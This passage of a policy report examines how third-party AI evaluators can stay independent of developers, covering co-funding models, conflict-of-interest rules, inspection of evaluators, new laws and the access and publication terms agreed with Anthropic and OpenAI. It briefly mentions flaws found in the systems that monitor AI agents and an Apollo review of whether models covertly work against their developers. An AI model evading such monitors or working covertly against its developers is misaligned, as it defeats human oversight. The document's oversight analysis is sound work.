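| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| Industry | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| Other | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Total | 12.97 | 13.25 |

EPA paid more in total but roughly halved its grants for the main programme. The accounts do not show how the industry's money was split between programmes. If all of it went to the main one, EPA's share of the combined EPA and industry funding for that programme fell from 45% to 30%. Two funders can therefore contribute equally overall but unequally to a particular programme, so a co-funded body should publish who pays for each part of its work.

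In September 2025 EPA awarded HEI $15 million over five years, or $3 million a year, according to the grants database HigherGov. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) gives a total of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or $5 million a year. HigherGov's entry for the new award lists clean air among its goals, but also American "energy dominance" and protecting jobs in the car industry.

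HEI still did better than some other researchers. The 19th (2025) reported that EPA had cancelled a grant for research on how heat and air pollution affect children's health in New York State, with a year of work left. Support from carmakers may have helped protect HEI, or EPA may have preferred its research plan.

HEI has also changed how it describes itself. In July 2025, the general text on its *Science on the 7th Livestream* page referred to "balanced funding" from government and industry. By February 2026, the same text on its *Registration is Now Open for HEI's Annual Conference 2026* page referred to "joint funding". The new wording fits HEI's accounts better, though HEI may have changed it for other reasons.

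HEI also has little in reserve. It spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025, and ended the year with $2.1 million in net assets that donors had not restricted to particular uses. If EPA stopped all its payments and HEI cut nothing, that money would last about two and a half months. HEI would presumably drop the energy work that EPA pays for, so the money would last somewhat longer.

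The institute's two main funders may also have less to disagree about. In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. The head of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, supported the change, calling the previous administration's standards "unachievable" (Roll Call, *EPA’s end to endangerment finding eases rules for carmakers*, 2026). But *EPA will stop regulating greenhouse gases* (Domonoske, 2026) reported that the repeal went further than carmakers wanted, because they feared a long legal battle and years of uncertainty.

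The repeal concerned greenhouse gases, while HEI mostly studies pollutants that people breathe in. Carmakers and EPA could still disagree about soot. But if a regulator wants weaker rules as much as the industry does, its funding no longer balances the industry's.

### The tobacco industry's research council

A scientific board cannot make up for funders who all want the same answer. In January 1954 American cigarette companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, a newspaper advertisement promising to pay for research on smoking and health. They said a scientist of national reputation would run the research, advised by scientists with no stake in the cigarette business. The body they set up later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

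The council recruited respected scientists and funded much legitimate research. But the companies used its existence to claim that the question of smoking and disease was still open, long after the evidence was overwhelming. Their lawyers also picked some "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board. The council closed under the legal settlements of 1998, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had used it as part of a decades-long fraud.

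On paper, the council had some of HEI's features, including outside scientists and grants to universities. But none of its funders stood to gain from proof that cigarettes kill, and the companies could make appointments without a regulator's agreement. HEI's research committee selects every study, so a sponsor's lawyers have no separate way to get their own projects approved. HEI must also publish a full report of each study with a critical commentary, which makes it harder for a sponsor to advertise the research while ignoring its findings.

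The two industries also had different needs. Cigarette companies could keep selling as long as the link between smoking and cancer seemed unsettled, so inconclusive research suited them. They could fund excellent work on the biology of cancer and still mislead people, provided little of it examined whether cigarettes were the cause. Carmakers, however, were legally required to test their emissions, and EPA was going to set limits whether or not the science was finished.

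### When opposed funders help

HEI's history suggests four conditions for this kind of funding, although one institute cannot prove that all of them are necessary.

The funders have to fear opposite mistakes. A carmaker loses money if a study exaggerates the harm from exhaust, while a regulator that takes its job seriously worries more about a study that misses real harm. As in the theory of competing sources, two funders who would welcome the same error provide no protection against it, even if they dislike each other. Interests can change after an election, so the body should check whether its funders still fear opposite mistakes each time it renews its funding.

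The opposed funders should also pay similar shares, for several years at a time. Even then, each has more power than its share suggests, because of what would happen if it left. Without EPA, HEI would lose about half its income and depend on carmakers, so its next reassuring report would persuade hardly anyone. Funders like this should have to give long notice before leaving, and preferably pay in advance.

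Neither funder can have a veto over a study, a reviewer or a report. HEI's sponsors can veto directors, which is easier to defend because they do so before anyone knows what the studies will find. They might, however, agree only on people who avoid trouble. Long terms would help, since a director who does not need reappointment can risk annoying both sides.

Finally, both funders need an answer that the other will accept. Otherwise, whoever benefits from the current situation can keep asking for more research. A legal deadline can create this need, as the Clean Air Act did for carmakers.

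### Are rival AI developers opposed in this sense?

Competing AI developers that fund the same body have opposed interests in its verdict on a particular model, because the model's maker wants it to pass and the others would gain if it failed. But they may still want the same tests.

Suppose five developers have equal shares of the market, and failing an evaluation costs a developer $100 million in lost business. A stricter test raises every developer's chance of failing by 11 percentage points, about the difference between the rigorous and lenient evaluators in the earlier example. Each developer then expects to lose another $11 million from its own failures. If the lost business is split equally among the other four, each also expects to gain $11 million more from its rivals' failures, so it has no reason to care how strict the test is.

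If a quarter of those customers give up on AI instead of switching, the expected gain falls to $8.25 million and all five developers prefer the lenient test. They would prefer it more strongly if one company's failure led to new restrictions on everybody. A developer with an unusually safe model might still prefer the stricter test. If that test raised its own chance of failing by only 5 percentage points, it would expect to lose $5 million and gain $8.25 million.

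Developers therefore share an interest in leniency unless some are much safer than others and know it. A body that they fund together should not let them set the pass mark, but it could use their rivalry by letting each propose tests for the others' models. The evaluator would run the tests, so the developer proposing them would not see its rivals' models. A developer that tried hard to find a fault in a rival's model and admitted finding none would be reporting against its own interest.

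A better counterpart to EPA would be someone who loses when a dangerous model passes. Insurers would lose money, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $100 million or $100 billion. A government has a duty to care about the larger loss, though it may also want its own country's developers to beat foreign ones.

The new funder would need an equal say in appointing the board, and the evaluators would need access that no developer could withdraw. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers largely control what evaluators examine, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. If a government paid half the cost without changing those arrangements, it would mostly be subsidising the developers' evaluations.

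Developers may also lack the carmakers' need for findings that the other side accepts. Carmakers agreed to share control of HEI when their own tests were not going to satisfy the EPA. By contrast, even the Illinois audit law lets developers choose any qualified auditor.

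## Setting conflict-of-interest rules and checking the evaluators

Even if a fund assigns the evaluator and funders with opposing interests split the cost, the person running the test may own shares in the developer, be married to one of its engineers or hope to work there. An evaluator's charter, the document that sets out how it governs itself, has to address these personal interests.

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
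|---|---|
| Staff, directors and their close family hold no shares in developers | A tester loses money when a model fails |
| No pay or bonus depends on a result | The evaluator earns more for one verdict than for another |
| Anyone with a personal stake steps aside (recusal) | The person with most to lose decides the verdict |
| The body sells no consulting to companies it evaluates | The evaluator protects a bigger contract, or ends up testing its own advice |
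| Staff wait before moving between developer and evaluator, in either direction | A tester reviews his own old work or goes easy on his next employer |
| Directors serve fixed terms that nobody can renew | A director softens a report to win reappointment |
| The body can dismiss directors and senior testers only for stated causes | A funder gets rid of whoever wrote an unwelcome report |
| The body publishes a register of interests | Outsiders can't tell whether anyone follows the other rules |

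A director can formally recuse herself from an evaluation and still influence it. If she sets the testers' salaries, the testers have a reason to produce the result they know she would prefer. The charter should name a substitute who reports to the board, not to her, and she should not see drafts.

It is harder for an American public body to protect its members from dismissal than for a private one. When Congress created the PCAOB, the board that oversees company auditors, it let the SEC remove board members only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010 because the SEC's own commissioners were also protected, which left the president with too little control. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021. A private body can write the protection into its contracts. Kalkar and colleagues report that no one can end the contract of a member of Meta's Oversight Board unless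 a separate group of trustees, who serve fixed terms, agrees.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard with a checklist. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. The organisations that wrote the standard have to meet it themselves, which gave them a reason to choose conditions they could already satisfy.

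Kalkar and colleagues describe the clause on shares as requiring people to step aside from an evaluation if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in the evaluated company. "Direct" presumably excludes shares held through a fund. That exclusion is sensible for an index fund of 500 companies, but less so for a venture fund with a tenth of its money in one developer.

"Immediate family" needs a definition too, and American rules for financial auditors offer one. An auditor's spouse and dependants may not own any shares in the client. A wider group, including parents, siblings and adult children, may not hold jobs there that influence the accounts.

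AEF-1 also sets conditions on access to models and on pay that depends on findings, according to Dave and colleagues. Its clauses on employment and ownership have drawn the most detailed criticism, from Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He objects that the employment check misses people who recently left the company, its former consultants and people with a pending job offer. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns part of them, but nothing expressly stops a competitor from controlling them. Donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

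Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented family. A man helps found a developer with his father's money. He then gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an evaluator that his father's charity funds. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that a harsh report would mean no more invitations to evaluate.

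The story is a fair test of how the rules are written, but a gap in a rule shows only what evaluators could do without breaking it. Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured", a claim that would require evidence that a conflict had changed a finding. Most of the gaps are also easy to close. For example, American federal officials must step aside from matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, and an evaluator could copy that rule in a sentence. But evaluators cannot remove the fear of losing future access by regulating their own staff.

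The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which Accenture's agreement with Anthropic fails to satisfy. The letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it. This rule covers all frontier companies, so it would also stop a rival of the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. The letter also requires evaluators to keep full editorial control and to reduce their conflicts of interest as well as disclose them, but it is not binding.

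### What the ban on auditors' consulting achieved

Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling eight kinds of service to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Tax advice remains legal if the client's audit committee, a group of its directors, approves it in advance. The act also requires the lead auditor to hand over to a colleague after five years, and bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

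The evidence that consulting had corrupted audits is weaker than the Enron story suggests. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts and found no consistent link between corrections and fees for internal auditing or computer systems, two of the services Congress had banned. Corrections were more common among companies that bought some miscellaneous services from their auditor, but less common among those that bought more tax advice, perhaps because the auditor understood them better.

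Comparing audits before and after 2002 doesn't settle the matter either, because the act also introduced inspections of auditors and new duties for chief executives, and any improvement could have come from those.

There is a stronger case that the ban made auditors appear more independent. Krishnan, Sami and Zhang (2005) found that share prices responded less to a company's reported earnings when the company paid its auditor a lot for non-audit services, which suggests that investors trusted the figures less.

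Kalkar and colleagues want to extend the ban to AI by stopping evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Without such a rule, an evaluator could report a weakness, sell the developer a fix, and then test its own fix in its next evaluation.

The American ban applies client by client, so an accounting firm may advise one bank and audit another, and the largest firms have built big consulting businesses this way. The Forum's letter is stricter, since it rules out significant business with any frontier company. The stricter version makes sense because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A firm that advises four of them and evaluates the fifth has little reason to upset an industry that provides so much of its income.

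A separate SEC rule bars nearly all business relationships between an auditor and its client, apart from buying the client's products as an ordinary customer. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new public audit clients for six months because it had gone into business with PeopleSoft, a software company whose accounts it was auditing. If the same rule applied to AI evaluation, Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and running a joint business group with it.

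### Friendships, shared beliefs and the next job

A register of shareholdings does not record an evaluator's friendships. METR's disclosure that people on one project had close relationships with developers' employees is unusual. Even a complete register of friendships would be hard to use, since readers can't tell how much a friendship matters.

People can favour a client even when they have no money at stake. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Those told to imagine that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules, even though nobody paid them for that answer. An evaluator who spends months in a developer's office with its engineers has a much stronger relationship with the company than those auditors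 had with an imaginary client. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors work inside power plants, has long limited how many years an inspector may stay at one site.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who were paid more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt the listener had been warned. The listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up the difference. Students guessing the value of coins are very different from professional evaluators, but the result is a reason to remove a conflict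 where possible instead of just disclosing it.

Evidence on how the prospect of a future job affects evaluators comes from credit rating agencies. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts gave a company more generous ratings before leaving to work for it. Kempf (2020), however, found that investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been accurate. The hope of a good job can therefore encourage careful work while still biasing an analyst towards one employer. A waiting period for new jobs that applies only to companies an evaluator has recently tested would deal with the bias and keep most of the incentive to be accurate.

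Waiting periods also protect secrets, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists them among the ways to reassure a developer that an evaluator won't take its methods to a competitor. But someone has to pay people while they wait, and a small nonprofit will lose recruits if it asks them to spend a year idle. The body should budget for paid leave, or start new recruits on models from companies other than their former employers.

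Beliefs are the hardest conflict to regulate, since everyone who knows enough to test a frontier model has an opinion about AI. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have views, but ask them not to let those views decide the findings in advance. They point to forensic science, which has had to protect honest experts from their own expectations. One of its methods is to make examiners record what they see in the evidence before they learn about the suspect. An AI evaluator could write down its pass mark before testing and have somebody grade the answers without knowing whose model produced them.

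### Do evaluators end up serving developers?

In an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members belong to the field they are supposed to check. He gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

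Campaigners for stricter audits can also come from AI companies. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI endorsed the bill that became Illinois' audit law.

Developers could capture evaluators without anyone being dishonest. Evaluators who used to work for developers may regard the developers' way of describing risk as normal. They depend on developers for access, their friends work there, and a developer is the most likely place for them to earn several times their salary. Each of these inclines them toward the developers' views. If an evaluation organization with different ideas got less access, it would publish less and might eventually close. The field would then agree with the developers even though no one had changed their mind.

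Defenders reply that the expertise hardly exists anywhere else. Some former employees may also have left because they disagreed with the company, and would judge it more harshly than a stranger would. Close ties haven't stopped evaluators from finding faults. During METR's three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

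That is only a limited point in METR's favour, because a company can fix a vulnerability in a monitoring system and take credit for inviting the tester. A finding that would delay a profitable model by six months would be a better test of independence.

The reply justifies hiring people from developers, but not hiring only them or letting them test their former employer. Suppose 200 people in the world could do a certain evaluation, and 120 of them have worked for a developer in the past three years, including 30 for the company under evaluation. Barring everyone with a recent developer job would leave 80 people. Barring only the company's own former staff would leave 170, and the body could fill some places with people from nuclear safety or medicine who have spent their careers questioning manufacturers' claims. They would not know what to look for at first, but they would ask questions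 that insiders had stopped asking.

### Who checks the evaluators

Few outsiders can tell whether an evaluator keeps the promises in its charter. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body that licenses, or "designates", evaluators check this. The body would also inspect evaluators' past work and could revoke their designation. It would not do evaluations itself, because it would then be competing with the organisations it licensed. The body could be outside government. ABET, for example, is an American nonprofit that has long used experts from the field to accredit university engineering courses.

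When designating evaluators, an oversight body can only test what someone knows how to measure. At first that means checking an evaluator's technical knowledge, procedures and declarations of interest. Later the body could require proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, which analyse samples whose contents only the examiner knows. The best of these tests are disguised as ordinary work so that the laboratory can't take special care over them. An AI evaluator could be tested in the same way, with a model in which the developer had planted a dangerous capability. Kalkar and colleagues note that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

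The PCAOB is the most developed example of inspection. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its staff choose particular audits, read the files and check whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign. They found too little evidence in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rates for all audits are probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits for being risky, and a deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, these deficiencies occurred although auditors had a century of settled methods and knew that an inspector might read their files, whereas AI evaluators have no settled methods and no inspectors.

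There is some evidence that the inspections work. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those auditing companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients' earnings showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways from those that don't, but this comparison is more informative than one between American audits before and after 2002.

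Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. KPMG hired people from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over those files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on training exams. An oversight body for AI needs its own waiting periods before staff can join the evaluators they inspect, and it should keep its choice of cases secret until just before each inspection.

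Kalkar and colleagues propose that inspectors examine a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes evaluations and those that have drawn credible complaints. The number they examine matters. If an evaluator writes ten reports a year and three draw unsupported conclusions, an inspector who rechecks two at random has a 53% chance of finding at least one bad report. Rechecking four raises the chance to 83%. Since most AI evaluators produce few reports, inspecting nearly half of them would be affordable, at least for a while.

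Penalties should increase in steps. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, an evaluator gets a deadline to correct a minor fault. If it reached an unsupported conclusion, it must redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it gets no new assignments while the oversight body reconsiders its status.

The intermediate steps matter because the final one, closing the evaluator, is so hard to use. Andersen gave up its audit practice in 2002 after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2005, too late to save the firm. Four large accounting firms were left, and a regulator that closed another would leave many big companies without a realistic choice of auditor. In AI there may be only one good evaluator for a given danger, and it will know that it is too important to close. The oversight body could instead suspend individuals, or make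 a second organisation repeat the work, without losing the evaluator.

### What the laws require

Several governments now ask for independent evaluators, but they mean different things by "independent". The American entries in this table, except the White House accord, are based on the survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Which developers need an evaluation | What evaluators need |
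|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | To be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | None | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" to win state designation |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | None specified | To register with the state by 2029 |
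| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026, as a pilot | None, as it is voluntary | Selection by the state as one of up to five bodies |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill before Congress since July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | A licence through the Department of Commerce |
| EU Code of Practice | Open to developers since July 2025 | Signatories with the riskiest general-purpose models | To be "adequately qualified" and "independent external evaluators" |
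| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | The signatories | To be "an independent external auditor or evaluator" |

Illinois has the strongest duty on developers already in law, but its test of auditor independence concerns money. The law requires developers to hire their own auditors, so the test evidently allows the audit fee. It must be aimed at ownership, investments and other business, and somebody will have to decide how much other business is too much. On an ordinary reading, it wouldn't cover an auditor whose best friend runs the developer's safety team or who expects to work for the developer next year.

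California's SB 813 instead leaves the judgement to a state agency, which can consider more than money. SB 813's weakness is that developers can ignore the evaluators the agency approves. Connecticut gives developers a reason to take part, because a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This also makes lenient evaluators more valuable to developers, so the state will have to choose its five evaluators carefully. The FRONTIER AI Act would combine compulsory evaluation with a public licence, but it is still a bill.

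Two other American proposals deal with bad evaluators more directly. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its independence were compromised or its methods became obsolete. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Evaluators need some protection, or a rich developer could use lawsuits to silence them. But the draft would also protect an evaluator that carelessly passed a dangerous model, which is a more likely failure than deliberate fraud.

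Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that those who sign must use independent external evaluators. The Code makes exceptions, for instance if an early search finds nobody qualified, which could realistically happen in such a small field. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on what qualifications and independence should mean, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

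The White House accord is the least binding, although its signatories are the best known. According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. A company that hired a friendly evaluator might violate the accord without breaking any law.

### One evaluator under all the rules

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator has an income of $10 million a year, including $2.5 million from software that monitors AI agents. Developer A pays $1 million of that $2.5 million. The director's husband used to work for A and still holds $600,000 of its shares. A now wants the nonprofit to evaluate its new model, and so does A's rival, Developer B.

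Suppose an organisation evaluates models from two frontier developers, A and B, and its director's husband owns shares in A. Under AEF-1's rule on shares, the director steps aside from the evaluation of A and her colleagues carry on. American rules for financial auditors would be stricter. Because she supervises the work, her husband's shares would disqualify the whole organisation until he sold them. The shares also create a conflict of interest in the evaluation of B, since they might rise if B's model failed. A rule that covers only shares in "the evaluated company" would not prevent this, so a charter should cover shares in any frontier developer.

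The software contract is a bigger conflict of interest than the shares, although a newspaper would probably focus on the husband. If a bad report cut A's share price by 5%, the couple would lose $30,000. If A cancelled the contract, the nonprofit would lose a tenth of its income and perhaps five jobs. The testers know this, so they have a reason to avoid criticizing A even when the director is recused.

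A ban like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley would require the nonprofit to end its contract with A before evaluating A, partly so that it would not be testing its own software. The ban would still allow it to sell the software to B's competitors while evaluating B. If a contract worth 10% of the nonprofit's income counts as significant business, the Forum's letter would bar it from being an embedded evaluator at either company.

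The outcome is less clear under the laws. In Illinois, the nonprofit's lawyers could argue that it is financially independent of A because 90% of its income comes from elsewhere, and that the husband's shares aren't the nonprofit's money. A critic could reply that few organisations would happily lose a tenth of their income. California's agency could refuse to designate the nonprofit, but A could hire it anyway. Under the White House accord, A would make its own choice.

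The nonprofit could solve most of this itself by selling its software only to businesses that don't develop frontier models, though it would lose at least the $1 million from A. Its director's husband could sell his shares in A if the company is listed on a stock exchange or lets former employees sell. If he can't or won't sell, she would have to step aside from every evaluation of a frontier model, and because the nonprofit does little else, the board would need a different director.

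## Negotiating access and the right to publish

Even an evaluator with sound finances and strict conflict-of-interest rules depends on the developer for access. The developer decides which records the evaluator may open, how long it may stay, which employees it may question and, under some contracts, what it may publish. A developer can use these powers to influence a report without threatening anyone, because an honest evaluator that is shown too little may write a mild report in good faith.

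METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI also removed specified information from the report before publication.

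The two nonprofits edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this risk had influenced some of their decisions about the text.

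### The terms METR accepted in early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit reports to the company for approval. This time no company could block the public report, and METR sent each one a draft a week ahead only to notify it.

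Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also leave the project without METR disclosing its departure. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four named took part and then left. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting detail was removed without readers being told.

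METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each choice is defensible, but readers can't tell which of the four companies was the most careless.

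A simple list of redactions can show readers what kind of evidence they are missing without giving away secrets, as one did for METR's earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5. When someone asked about the report, METR's Lucas Sato replied that METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said that none of this had changed its conclusions.

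### The pledges of September and the bargaining of October

When Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". It also said assessors and developers should agree on scope and access before testing, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

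In private, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a developer could count as confidential.

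Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

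Anonymous sources in a negotiation may be trying to help their own side, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of what these sources said. OpenAI's reply doesn't match the terms of a pilot the company had run that summer. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, although they expected more openness in future.

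METR published its own proposed terms on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. An earlier METR proposal, published in July, covered investigations after an incident, including the questions to answer, the access needed and how to share the findings. According to Tom's Guide, investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

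Private interviews matter because an employee will be more careful with a manager in the room. Without a publication deadline, a developer could spend months discussing redactions while it released the model and then replaced it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

A day later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

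Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from evaluators. It worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

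METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. Reuters describes the three tiers that the company is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- Those in the third get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

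SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

A trial period for a new evaluator is reasonable, since the company has not yet seen how it handles secrets. But a first-tier evaluator needs the company's approval for its first reports, and the same company decides whether to give it more freedom later. This gives the evaluator a reason to make those reports agreeable. Anthropic could reduce this incentive by publishing its criteria for promotion, basing them on security and competence, and setting a date for the decision.

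### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. OpenAI promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

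Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward this behavior, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's access is limited to those claims and to particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

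METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI chose the subject, but METR will set its own priorities within it. They have also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, which will cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

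Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It may be very useful to OpenAI, but readers should not count it as a fourth independent check.

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On the known terms he is right, because OpenAI chooses which staff the evaluators may question, a restriction employees don't normally face. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman pledged. It calls this a first phase, so it could still meet Altman's pledge.

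The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo, along with the two earlier arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | METR's Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months | Two people for three weeks | One-month assessment window |
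| Limits on access | No customer data, privileged information or architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Best internal models and selected non-public information |
| Who sets the questions | METR chooses its methods and criteria, according to Anthropic | Four claims agreed with OpenAI | Review confined to the monitoring system | METR, in a process worked out with the companies |
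| Who approves publication | METR decides | Apollo decides, with a special rule for what staff say | Both sides agreed to publish only a summary | METR decides, but companies approve use of their non-public information |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidentiality, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Sensitive information | Any non-public information about the company |
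| Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Yes, and dispute them | Yes, and explain their effect | No | Yes, but METR noted only those it judged highly relevant |

### Attestation

Under a special rule, Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

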